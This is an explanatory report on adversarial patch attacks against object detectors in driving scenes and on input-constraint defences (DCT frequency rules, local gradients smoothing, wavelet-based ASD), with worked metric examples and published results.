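# Input constraints as a defence against adversarial patches on object detectors in driving scenes

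## Patch attacks on driving detectors and the idea of constraining the input

An object detector is a machine-learning model that finds the objects in an image and gives a position and a label for each. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems run detectors on their camera images to find pedestrians, other vehicles, traffic lights and signs. An adversarial patch is a pattern that makes a detector miss objects in the scene or report objects that are not there. An attacker computes the patch's pixels, then prints it or inserts it into the image.

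An input constraint is a defence against patches that checks each camera image against a rule about what it may contain and repairs whatever breaks the rule before the detector runs. This can work only as far as patches differ from ordinary scenery in ways that a simple rule can express. They often do, because attack software tends to produce dense fine detail and crowded, vivid colours, and roads have little of either. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) set out the idea formally in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* and tried three such rules on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They rewrote and retitled the paper in December 2024, but the formula and figures below come from the 2022 text.

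### What a detector returns, and how a patch interferes

For each candidate object, a detector outputs a box, a confidence that the box contains an object, and a probability for every class it has learned. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, represent a prediction as the box confidence paired with the vector of class probabilities. A prediction counts as a detection only if both the confidence and the class probability clear their thresholds. The detections then go to the software that plans the car's path. Some detectors, such as the YOLO family, produce all these outputs in a single pass. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, which Feng and colleagues defended, first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region.

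Research on fooling vision models began with faint noise. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition: an altered image is adversarial if the model labels it differently from the original, a human labels the two alike, and the perceptual distance between them is below a small threshold. The attacker typically adds a noise image $\delta$ to the original image $x$, changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice. This requires write access to the image inside the car's computer, which someone at the roadside does not have.

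A patch gives up invisibility in exchange for access. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, describe the patched image as follows (with $q$ here for the content of the patch, to keep it apart from the noise $\delta$):

$$x' = (1-p)\odot x + p\odot q$$

The mask $p$ equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can replace the scene inside the patch with any colours the printer and camera can reproduce, but cannot change anything outside it. Printing works well enough in practice that Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *APRICOT*, could assemble over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, at varied distances, angles and light levels. Sharma and colleagues count a patch's visibility to people as its only limitation, and a mild one, since people seldom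 take part in the systems that process these images.

Adversarial patches look the way they do because of how attackers compute them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the common method in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. The attacker starts from noise, pastes it into many images under random scaling and rotation, measures the detector's error, and adjusts the pixels to increase that error, over hundreds or thousands of steps. Many attacks also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths the patch a little. The method does not otherwise restrict the patch's appearance, and Sharma and colleagues attribute the irregular, random-looking patterns to this lack of restriction. So the texture that an input constraint looks for is a by-product of an unrestricted search, and much of the dispute over this kind of defence is about whether attacks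 need it.

Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, which make only one decision per image, naming its main subject. A detector considers many overlapping regions, and a patch meant to hide an object has to disrupt detection in all the regions that cover it. A car's camera also records video, so a patch that works in one frame but fails in the next achieves little. Zhao and colleagues point out that the patch has to work in most frames while its distance and angle keep changing.

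### Hiding and appearing attacks on the road

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. The attacker can do this by pushing either the box confidence or the probability of the object's class below its threshold. The natural targets on a road are stop signs and pedestrians, and the damage depends on how long the object stays hidden. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road. At that speed, a car travels nearly 17 metres, most of its braking distance, during one second of missed detections.

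*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* tested the pedestrian case from a moving car.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes an experiment in which a pedestrian wore a patch on an A4 sheet on their chest while a phone inside a car filmed the approach until contact. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when it carried the patch. Patches usually become less effective with distance. In photographs that Zheng and colleagues took of 30 printed patches, the detector's average precision rose from about 60% close up to 85% at 9 metres. Zhao and colleagues designed their patches to work at longer range and report success at up to 25 metres, which is far enough to matter for braking.

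Recovering a detection late can be almost as bad as not recovering it. *AdROD* (2026) describes a simulated car that should stop at a stop sign carrying patches. One version of the defence started only after the car had lost track of the sign for several frames, which left less distance for braking at high speed. The car braked earlier with a version that ran on every frame. An input constraint also runs on every frame, so it avoids this particular delay.

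An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. The likely harm is that a car brakes hard for a phantom stop sign or pedestrian while traffic follows close behind. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes roadside patches that sign-recognition software mistakes for a particular sign but a human driver would not recognise as one. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) puts the patch on pedestrians' T-shirts, where the detector mistakes it for a stop sign. The effect is stronger when several pedestrians stand together, and they can stop the attack by walking apart.

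An attack that fools the detector does not always change how the car drives. *Dynamic Deception* reports cases in which the detector produced many false stop signs but the vehicle kept driving, and it does not establish why. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems and found 100% success against certain functions, but much lower success overall than academic results had suggested. A likely reason is that commercial systems commonly remember where they have registered a sign. This memory should weaken a hiding patch that starts to work only after the sign has been registered, though it might also prolong a brief false detection. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) warns that detections feed planning and control with little or no human oversight,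 so later stages can amplify an error as well as absorb it. Most tests of patch defences measure only the detector's output, so they do not show how the vehicle would respond.

### Scoring a detector

All the usual scores start from intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well a predicted box fits the true one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area the two boxes cover together}}$$

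If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, the boxes overlap by 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Feng and colleagues accept a box as a match at an IoU of 0.5.

Four further scores come with Armory, a software framework for testing models under attack, which also supplied the CARLA images for the 2022 experiments. Its *metrics package* defines them as follows, counting only predicted boxes with a score above 0.5:

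- The true positive rate is the share of real objects that have a matching box with the correct label.
- The misclassification rate is the share of real objects that have a matching box with the wrong label.
- The disappearance rate is the remaining share of real objects.
- Hallucinations per image is the number of predicted boxes that match no real object.

Suppose a scene contains a car, a pedestrian and a traffic light, and the detector returns four boxes.

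| Box | Where it lies | Label and score | IoU | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on the car | car, 0.95 | 0.67 | true positive |
| B | on the traffic light | pedestrian, 0.80 | 0.70 | misclassification |
| C | on empty road | car, 0.60 | 0 | hallucination |
| D | on the pedestrian | pedestrian, 0.30 | 0.75 | nothing: score too low |

The true positive rate, the misclassification rate and the disappearance rate are each one third, and there is one hallucination. The pedestrian counts as having disappeared because box D, although it fits well, has a score below 0.5.

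Mean average precision (mAP) uses the low-scoring boxes too. For each class, one ranks the boxes with that label by score and calculates precision and recall at each step down the list. Precision is the share of boxes down to that point that are correct, and recall, as MathWorks defines it, is the number of correct boxes divided by the number of real objects. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Roboflow's *Legacy Metrics* distinguishes mAP at a single IoU threshold from a stricter version averaged over a range of thresholds. Feng and colleagues use a single threshold of 0.5.

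In the example, the "car" list is A, C. The only real car comes first, so the average precision is 1, and the phantom car below it doesn't change that. The "pedestrian" list is B, D, and the real pedestrian comes second, when half the boxes so far are correct, so the average precision is 0.5. No box is labelled "traffic light", so the average precision for that class is 0. The mAP is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. How much a phantom lowers mAP depends on its confidence. If the phantom car's score rises from 0.60 to 0.99, it moves above the real car, the average precision for cars drops to 0.5, and mAP drops to 0.33, while the other four scores stay the same.

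In Feng and colleagues' 2022 results, the patch attack cut the undefended detector's mAP from 44.67% to 19.33%. Hallucinations rose from 0.81 to 7.2 per image, but the true positive rate fell only from 52.74% to 51.64%. In effect they tested an appearing attack, so the drop in mAP is very little evidence about hiding attacks. Their text describes hallucinations and misclassifications as percentages of predicted boxes, but their numbers fit Armory's definitions better, because the hallucination column is a count and the other three rates add up to 100% in every row of the main results. The detector also missed about 44% of the labelled objects before any attack. The paper notes that the labels include many small boxes with no object behind them, which probably accounts for some of those misses.

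### Filters that change the whole image

Cleaning an image before a model processes it is an old idea. The best-known filters are JPEG compression, blurring and colour-depth reduction. JPEG divides the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the fine ones most heavily. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. Colour-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels.

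These methods suit faint noise because the noise is often smaller than the rounding. If a filter reduces 256 brightness levels to 8, each band is 32 levels wide. Noise that brightens a pixel by 4 levels moves it into the next band only if the pixel was already within 4 levels of the edge, which happens about one time in eight. Otherwise, the rounding removes the noise. A patch that runs from black to bright red crosses every band, so its pattern survives. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that denoising and rescaling are weak against patches because there is no limit on how much a patch can change pixel values. JPEG compression did help against faint noise in HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, a guide to a library for testing models, where it raised a detector's mAP under attack from 0.085 to 0.274. That score is still poor, and the attack took only a single step.

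These defences are applied to every image, so they also reduce accuracy on images without a patch. JPEG compression is the baseline defence for the CARLA detection task in Armory's *Scenarios*, and Armory published results with and without it. On clean images from the development set, the filter lowered a camera-only detector's mAP from 0.78 to 0.62. On two test sets, mAP fell from 0.74 to 0.61 and from 0.74 to 0.56. Most of the loss came from missed objects. On the development set, the disappearance rate rose from 0.15 to 0.37, while hallucinations fell from 6.2 to 3.0 per image. For a car, the increase in missed objects matters more than the drop in hallucinations.

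The filter did not reliably help under attack either. Armory reports that, against a standard patch attack, the filter raised mAP from 0.32 to 0.41 on the hallucination test set but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.42 on the disappearance test set and from 0.69 to 0.50 on the development set. These sets hold only 20 to 25 images each, and the size of the loss is uncertain. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports a smaller loss on clean images in an earlier round, from 0.76 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.74. A detector that received depth readings as well as colour lost nothing in the later round (0.79 without the defence, 0.80 with it), though the tables do not include the name of that defence.

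HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* shows the effect of lowering JPEG's quality setting. The setting applies to the whole image, so compression strong enough to damage a patch also damages a distant traffic light, which may be a dozen pixels across. An attacker who knows about the filter can also usually compute a patch that survives it, a weakness that Feng and colleagues concede for this whole family of defences.

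A constraint changes only the parts of an image that break its rule. One of the three 2022 rules blacks out pixels whose surroundings contain many hues at high saturation. It changed about 33 of roughly 480,000 pixels per clean training image (the total is inferred from the paper's percentages), and about 5,900 pixels of the average patch. Some other defences are just as selective but train a separate model to find the patch and remove it, an approach that *PAD* (2024) reviews. A constraint needs no example patches to learn from, but someone still has to choose its thresholds.

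### The least change that satisfies the rule

Feng and colleagues begin with an ideal version of the defence. It would take any image, patched or not, and return the nearest image that belongs to the distribution of natural ones. Their objective reads:

$$\underset{f}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ \delta\sim S}\big[\,v\big(f(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(f(x))=0$$

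Here $f$ is the preprocessing function to be found. The natural image $x$ comes from the distribution $D$ of driving images. The change $\delta$ comes from $S$, the set of changes open to the attacker; for a patch, $\delta$ is zero outside the mask and unlimited inside it. The function $v$ measures the size of a difference between two images. The constraint function $c$ equals 0 exactly when an image belongs to the distribution. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over natural images and attacks. Among all functions whose output satisfies the constraint, argmin picks the one that changes its input least on average. The formula as printed imposes the constraint only on $f(x)$, but the surrounding text makes clear that the output for attacked images has to satisfy it as well.

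The average turns out to matter less than it seems. Since $f$ may treat every input separately, the average is smallest when the change to each single input is smallest. For any incoming image $z$ the solution is therefore

$$f(z)=\underset{z'\,:\,c(z')=0}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ v(z'-z)$$

or the nearest permitted image to $z$. If $z$ is already permitted, the nearest permitted image is $z$ itself, at distance zero, and the function returns it untouched. This is why the ideal function would cost nothing on clean images. It also does not need to separate the scene from the attack, which is fortunate, because at test time the car has only the sum $x+\delta$.

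For a very simple rule, the least-change repair is clamping, which replaces a forbidden value with the nearest permitted one. If no colour value may exceed 200, a pixel at 150 stays unchanged and a pixel at 230 becomes 200, a change of 30. Setting the second pixel to 0 would also satisfy the rule, but would change it by 230. Of the three rules in the 2022 paper, only the one on rare colours makes a least-change repair, by moving a pixel to the nearest valid value. The other two black out whatever they flag, which destroys more of the patch, but also more of the scene when a rule flags something by mistake.

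The objective also does not include the detector. It does not require correct labels, or that $f(x+\delta)$ be close to the original $x$. For example, a poster with a photograph of a stop sign on it can naturally appear in a street, so the ideal function would leave it unchanged, and a detector might still report a stop sign. The defence therefore depends entirely on how tightly $c$ fits the images that really occur and how well the detector handles all of those images.

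Nobody can write down such a $c$, because it would have to accept every picture a car's camera might take, in any weather and at any hour, including pictures of unusual things on the road, and reject everything else. The number of possible colour images with 480,000 pixels has about 3.5 million digits, while the training set in the 2022 experiments held 4,727 images. Feng and colleagues explicitly rule out returning the nearest training image, because a pedestrian who was not in the training set must remain in the repaired image. They doubt that anyone will capture the true distribution soon, and note that doing so might solve the problem of adversarial inputs altogether. The distance $v$ is also hard to choose. Adding up pixel differences would treat moving a striped fence sideways by one stripe as a far larger change than deleting a distant pedestrian.

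Input-constraint defences approximate the distribution of natural driving images with a few hand-made rules, each describing a property that these images have and patches tend to lack. Each rule permits far too much by itself. A rule against dense fine detail, for example, allows any smooth image. But a patch has to satisfy all the active rules at once, so each added rule can only shrink the set of patches that get through unchanged. The hope is that this set shrinks towards the true distribution as rules are added. More rules also mean more mistakes on natural images, because a natural pixel is altered if any one rule flags it. A repair that satisfies one rule can also create something else that is unusual in driving images, such as a black rectangle in the middle of a street.

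### What makes a good rule

Feng and colleagues require a constraint to leave natural pixels unchanged and to remove much of the freedom that attackers exploit. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since allowing every image leaves clean images unharmed and allowing only black images stops every patch. To meet both, a constraint needs to use a property whose values differ widely between patches and natural scenery, so that a threshold can exclude most patches and little scenery.

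Counting the natural pixels that a rule changes is an easy and sensible first check, but some pixels matter more than others. Changing four hundred pixels in a hedge will probably not affect any detection, while changing the same number elsewhere could completely erase a distant traffic light. Evaluators also have to run the detector on clean images and check the disappearance rate along with mAP.

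The attacker's lost freedom is much harder to measure. The number of patch pixels that a rule changes, about 5,900 for the hue and saturation rule as noted above, shows only that patches break the rule when their makers had no reason to follow it. A patch that follows the rule might fool the detector just as well. The rule restricts the attacker in a way that matters only if the content it forbids helped to fool the detector. To find out, someone has to build the best patch they can within the rule and test it on the detector.

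## Limiting frequency content

The first rule that Feng and colleagues apply targets fine detail. They call it the DCT constraint, or more plainly, it is a frequency constraint. It blacks out a roughly rectangular region if dense detail fills the region and the depth map, which gives the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel, shows no strong edge inside it. The rule is meant to limit how many edges an attacker can put into a patch, and so how many distinct features the patch can present to the detector.

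### Spatial frequency and the discrete cosine transform

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky has low spatial frequencies, while gravel has high ones. Frequency is highest when the image alternates between dark and light at every pixel. As a patch moves away from the camera, its pattern covers fewer pixels and its frequency rises, until the camera can no longer resolve the pattern.

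The discrete cosine transform (DCT) measures how much of each frequency a block of pixels contains. JPEG compression relies on the same transform. For a block of 8×8 grey values, the DCT uses 64 fixed patterns, each the product of a wave running across the block and a wave running down it. The numbers $u$ and $v$, from 0 to 7, count the half-waves in the two directions. A pattern with $u=0$ does not vary from left to right, and one with $u=7$ changes sign between every pair of neighbouring columns. The amount of each pattern in the block is

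$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} g(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where $g(x,y)$ is the grey value at column $x$ and row $y$, $C(0)=1/\sqrt2$, and $C$ is 1 otherwise. The formula multiplies each pixel by the pattern's value at that point and adds the 64 products. If the light and dark parts of the block line up with those of the pattern, the products add up to a large number. If they are unrelated, the products mostly cancel. A large negative result means that the block contains the pattern with light and dark swapped.

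By convention, the 64 results (called coefficients) form a square table. $F(0,0)$, at the top left, is proportional to the block's average brightness, and frequency increases to the right and downwards. The lower-right quadrant holds the 16 coefficients for which $u$ and $v$ are both at least 4, so its patterns are fine in both directions at once. The frequency constraint adds up their sizes, ignoring signs:

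$$\text{score}=\sum_{u=4}^{7}\sum_{v=4}^{7}|F(u,v)|$$

### From scores to a black rectangle

The procedure in the 2022 paper has six steps.

1. **Find edges in the depth map.** The software runs Canny edge detection, a standard method for marking abrupt changes, with thresholds of 100 and 200. A change above 200 counts as an edge, and one between 100 and 200 counts only if it connects to a stronger one. Depth edges trace the outlines of objects, where one surface ends and a more distant one begins. A flat printed patch should have none inside it.
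2. **Score the image.** An 8×8 window slides across the image, and the software calculates the score at each position. This gives a map of where the fine detail is.
3. **Discard windows that contain a depth edge.** Their scores become zero. This protects the outlines of objects, and also natural detail that has depth, such as branches or railings against a distant background.
4. **Apply a median filter of size 17.** Each score becomes the middle value of the 289 scores in the 17×17 square around it. A high score survives only if at least 145 of those 289 are high, so isolated specks disappear and small gaps inside a detailed region close up.
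5. **Look for a region.** The software normalises the scores and keeps the pixels above 64/255. If these form no connected region of at least 500 pixels, it tries 32/255 and then 16/255. Starting high isolates the most detailed part of the image, and the lower thresholds catch weaker patterns.
6. **Test the largest region.** It has to fill at least 0.7 of its bounding rectangle, the mean original score in that rectangle has to be at least 300, and the region has to cover at least 3,000 pixels. If it passes all three tests, the software blacks it out.

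The fill test helps distinguish adversarial patches, which are mostly rectangular, from natural areas of texture, which are mostly ragged. The score test corrects a side effect of normalising, since even a smooth, empty road has a most detailed part. The area test spares small detailed objects, such as distant signs. Feng and colleagues chose these last three values from data, and the resulting rule alters an average of about 430 natural pixels per training image.

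The paper does not discuss two other consequences of its published steps. The software examines only the largest region, so it can remove at most one patch per image. The search in step 5 stops at 500 pixels while step 6 requires 3,000, so a small but very detailed object can end the search and then fail the area test. A larger, fainter patch elsewhere would then remain, because the software never reaches the lower threshold that would have found it. Testing every region at every threshold could easily fix both problems, though it would probably also black out more natural texture.

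### Which patterns reach the threshold

A few simple patterns illustrate what a score of 300 means. Their scores were calculated for this report, not taken from the paper, and assume grey values from 0 to 255 and the orthonormal DCT scaling in the formula above. The paper does not specify its scaling or how it handles colour.

| Pattern | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, one-pixel squares, from 0 to 255 | 1,530 |
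| Checkerboard, one-pixel squares, swing of 50 levels | 300 |
| Checkerboard, two-pixel squares, from 0 to 255 | 600 |
| Checkerboard, four-pixel squares, from 0 to 255 | 260 |
| Smooth ramp from dark to light along one axis | 0 |
| Upright one-pixel stripes, from 0 to 255 | 0 |

The first score comes from treating rows and columns separately. A row that alternates between +1 and −1 has non-zero coefficients only for odd $u$: about 0.51, 0.60, 0.90 and 2.56 for $u$ = 1, 3, 5 and 7. Only 5 and 7 fall inside the quadrant, and their coefficients add up to 3.46. The same holds for the columns, so the checkerboard's sum is 3.46 × 3.46, or about 12. Black and white pixels lie 127.5 levels either side of their average, which gives a score of 12 × 127.5 ≈ 1,530. If the two shades differ by only 50 levels, each lies 25 from the average and the score is 300, right at the threshold. A fairly faint pattern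 can therefore trigger the rule if it is fine enough. For larger squares, the score varies with the position of the window, and the table gives a rounded middle value. A checkerboard with four-pixel squares falls just short of the threshold even in black and white, the greatest possible contrast.

The ramp scores 0 because its brightness changes along only one axis, while the quadrant contains only coefficients for patterns that vary along both. This is the desired score for a ramp, but vertical or horizontal stripes of any contrast also score 0. Tilted stripes score above 0. The choice of quadrant probably helps on clean images, because streets are full of poles, kerbs and lane markings that line up with the axes of the image. However, it also lets an attacker use any number of axis-aligned stripes. The arithmetic doesn't show whether stripes alone can fool a detector.

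### Size and shape

An area of 3,000 pixels is equivalent to a square of about 55×55 pixels, or 0.6% of an image with 480,000 pixels. The rule exempts smaller patches by design, even if they contain dense detail.

The area threshold severely limits the distance at which the rule works. With an 800-pixel-wide image and a 90° field of view, a flat one-metre square facing the camera reaches the threshold of 3,000 pixels, or about 55 pixels across, only at about 7 metres. An A4 sheet, like the one on the pedestrian's chest in the earlier experiment, reaches it at less than 2 metres. At 20 metres, the braking distance from 60 km/h, a patch would have to be about 2.7 metres wide. A higher-resolution camera or a narrower field of view would increase these distances, but in this setup the rule mainly covers very large patches and those already close to the car. Lowering the threshold would extend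 the range but cause more mistakes on small natural objects.

The fill test also misses patches of certain shapes. A circle fills 79% of its bounding rectangle and passes, while a triangle fills only half and fails. If the rectangle has to line up with the image's axes, the usual default in image software, tilting a square patch by more than about 13° takes it below the 0.7 threshold. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume largely rectangular patches, and say other users can change this. A looser shape test would be easy to write, but the current one helps keep hedges and gravel from being mistaken for patches.

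### Reliance on depth

The procedure needs a depth map, which the CARLA data included for every image. A real car has to measure or estimate depth, and the result can be wrong. If the depth map missed a real edge, step 3 would no longer protect the natural detail there, and the software could black it out. A false edge inside a patch would make the software discard every window containing that edge, which could leave part of the patch in the image.

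Printed patterns can cause such errors in stereo cameras. A stereo system takes two pictures from slightly different positions, matches each point across them, and calculates distance from the shift between the matched points, which is larger for nearer objects. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repetition makes the matching ambiguous. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, a match at shift $d$ looks about as good as one at $d+s$ or $d+2s$. Suppose an object 10 metres away has a true shift of 20 pixels and carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A shift of 25 pixels fits about as well, but it would put the object 8 metres away.

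*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida press release from September, describes tests of this weakness. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, found it in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following car's perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Rampazzi points out that the problem can also arise without an attacker, and the release mentions the regular bars of a fence as an example. The release gives no figures for the size or frequency of the errors, and the team will present the full study at a security conference in November.

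Repetition does not always work. When *DepthVanish* tested a patch that simply repeated a pattern, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres, close to the true 7 metres. The paper concludes that a patch needs a more carefully optimised structure. But the Florida release reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, so the result probably depends on the pattern and the depth system. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole vehicle with a computed texture that made it blend into its background in the depth map. A human model with such a texture also blended in.

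All three attacks target depth estimation, and none was tested against the frequency constraint. To escape the constraint, a patch would need false depth edges in its interior, not just around its border. One false edge removes only the windows that touch it, and the median filter may close the gap. The attacker would need enough false edges to break the patch into pieces of fewer than 3,000 pixels while still fooling the detector, which is harder than fooling either system alone. But a physical attacker may not need to fool the depth system, because mounting the patch in several pieces at different distances would create real depth edges. The spacing needed depends on how the depth map scales distance.

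The Florida team also developed a software change for conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. To defend AI models, they modified the models themselves. Such fixes would make the depth map a safer input for the frequency constraint, but they do not help against patches with real depth edges.

### Local gradients smoothing

The idea of looking for concentrated fine detail predates the 2022 paper. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used it to defend an image classifier, without a depth map or any assumption about shape. Their method calculates the gradient at each pixel, which is how steeply brightness changes there, and rescales the gradients to run from 0 to 1. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels and ignores every block whose mean gradient is 0.1 or less. In the remaining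 blocks it darkens each pixel according to its gradient $g$:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x\,(1-\lambda g)$$

The product $\lambda g$ cannot exceed 1. With the strongest setting, $\lambda=2.3$, a pixel turns completely black once its gradient reaches about 0.43, while flat areas inside a flagged block hardly change. The method therefore alters the block less than a solid black rectangle would. It also responds to stripes in any direction, because variation along one axis is enough to produce a gradient.

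In Naseer and colleagues' tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a patch covering about 4% of the image reduced the classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 0.8%. The defence at $\lambda=2.3$ restored accuracy under attack to 69.4%, but reduced accuracy on clean images to 71.1%. JPEG compression at a quality of 30 reduced accuracy on clean images by a similar amount, to 70.0%, but restored accuracy under attack to only 22.0%. With the defence at a weaker setting of $\lambda=1.5$, accuracy was higher on clean images (72.7%) but lower under attack (55.7%).

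Another attack was designed with the defence in mind. To improve a patch, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error, which means working backwards through the defence. This attack instead skips the defence in that calculation and treats the defence's output as equal to its input. It succeeded on 88% of images with no defence, 73% with JPEG compression and 18% with local gradients smoothing. The low success rate against local gradients smoothing may partly reflect a flaw in the attack rather than the strength of the defence, because the shortcut is a poor approximation for a defence that turns much of the patch black.

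Later evidence supports this suspicion. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented local gradients smoothing, placed it in front of a person detector, and computed patches by working backwards through the defence. Under this attack, the detector's average precision was lower with the defence (24.8%) than without it (37.0%). This suggests that the 2018 figures were optimistic, but does not refute them, because the task and the code were different.

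### Spectral decomposition

Zhang and colleagues propose a frequency defence of their own, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). It measures detail with the Haar wavelet transform, which works on blocks of 2×2 pixels. For a block with grey values $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the transform calculates three differences and a scaled average:

$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c),\quad A=\tfrac12(a+b+c+d)$$

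The differences capture changes from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. The averages form a new image of half the width and height, and the next level applies the same calculation to this smaller image. Three levels therefore cover detail on scales of 2, 4 and 8 pixels.

At each level, ASD combines the three differences into one intensity (the square root of the sum of their squares), averages it over a 3×3 neighbourhood, and flags places where the average exceeds a threshold. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.17 at the first level and doubles at each further level because $A$ is twice the true average. ASD then joins the flagged areas from all levels and blurs them.

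The simple patterns described earlier show how ASD differs from the frequency constraint. A one-pixel checkerboard has an intensity equal to its swing, so ASD flags it at a swing of 0.17, or about 43 grey levels, which is close to the 50 levels in the DCT example. But ASD flags one-pixel stripes at the same swing, while the DCT score for upright stripes is 0. Its third level also flags high-contrast squares four pixels wide. ASD has no minimum area, does not test shape and does not need depth.

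ASD also flags a lot of natural detail. Zhang and colleagues argue that this often does no harm, since a detector can find a person without the pattern on their T-shirt. But it matters for small objects, whose outlines are fine detail that the blurring can erase. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image (the original, and versions processed with one, two and three levels), pools the boxes, and removes duplicates.

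A patch with low contrast can still get through, so the full defence uses an adversarially trained detector, meaning that its training images included adversarial noise. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels.

#### Tests against attackers who know the defence

The main tests concern person detection, not driving, and use four attacks. AdvPatch pastes a patch onto people in photographs to imitate a cardboard sign, and AdvTshirt pastes a larger one to imitate a print on a moving shirt. AdvTexture covers the clothing of computer-generated people with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT does the same with four camouflage colours. In all four, the attacker tries to hide the person and has full access to the detector and the defence.

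For ASD, Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on AdvPatch. One backpropagates through the whole system. Another penalises large wavelet differences to keep the patch from being flagged. The third confines all pixel values to a band 0.17 wide around mid-grey, where no pattern can exceed the threshold. The table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN, in percent, and the ASD rows show the AdvPatch result for the strongest of the three attacks.

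| Detector training | Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary | Local gradients smoothing | 24.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary | ASD | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial | None | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Adversarial | Local gradients smoothing | 63.3 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Adversarial | ASD | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

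With ordinary training, the low-contrast patch was the most effective attack against ASD. It satisfies the frequency rule by construction, so it is a direct test of whether the rule takes away something the attacker needs. The score on clean images is about 96%. An unrestricted AdvPatch lowers the undefended detector's score by 59 points, while the low-contrast patch lowers the defended detector's score by about 38. The rule thus removes a little over a third of the damage, but the best patch that satisfies it is still a serious threat. ASD with ordinary training gives almost no protection against camouflage clothing.

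With adversarial training added, the score under the low-contrast patch is 92.7%, and the strongest attack becomes the one with the penalty, which leaves the score at 88.0%. On clean images of people, the combination scores 96.1%, almost the same as adversarial training alone (96.0%). On COCO, a general collection of everyday scenes with many kinds of object, a stricter version of mAP falls from 0.374 to 0.349. The COCO result is more relevant to driving, where the detector also has to find small and varied objects.

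The theoretical case for the combination is weaker than its results. Zhang and colleagues prove that small changes to every pixel cause only small changes in the wavelet differences. They then argue the converse, that an attacker who keeps the differences small has to make small pixel changes, which adversarial training can handle. This does not follow from their proof. Painting a dark shirt plain white changes its pixels enormously but leaves the differences near zero. ASD also converts the image to grey first, so vivid colours of equal brightness produce no differences. The attack with the penalty could exploit such gaps and still left the score at 88.0%, which is reassuring, though a search aimed specifically at them might do better.

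One of their experiments seems to count against the DCT. When they replaced the wavelet transform with a DCT, the score against AdvPatch dropped from 88.0% to 55.4%, about what adversarial training achieves alone. They attribute the drop to the DCT describing the whole image without recording where the detail lies. The 2022 rule avoids that problem by using small windows, so the comparison is little evidence against it. However, when used alone, the rule left mAP at 18.33% under the most damaging attack, slightly below the undefended 19.33%.

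ASD is also slow in its full form. On one graphics card, detection took 22.5 milliseconds per image without a defence, 23.3 with a single processed version and 56.8 with all four. The single version scored 78.9% against AdvPatch, so it provides most of the benefit while adding only 0.8 milliseconds per image.

Pooling the boxes from all four versions helps against hiding attacks because the detector needs to find the person in only one version. It creates a further problem in defending against appearing attacks, which the detection tests do not include, because a phantom stop sign also needs to appear in only one version, and one of the four is the unprocessed original.

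## Limiting hue, saturation and colour

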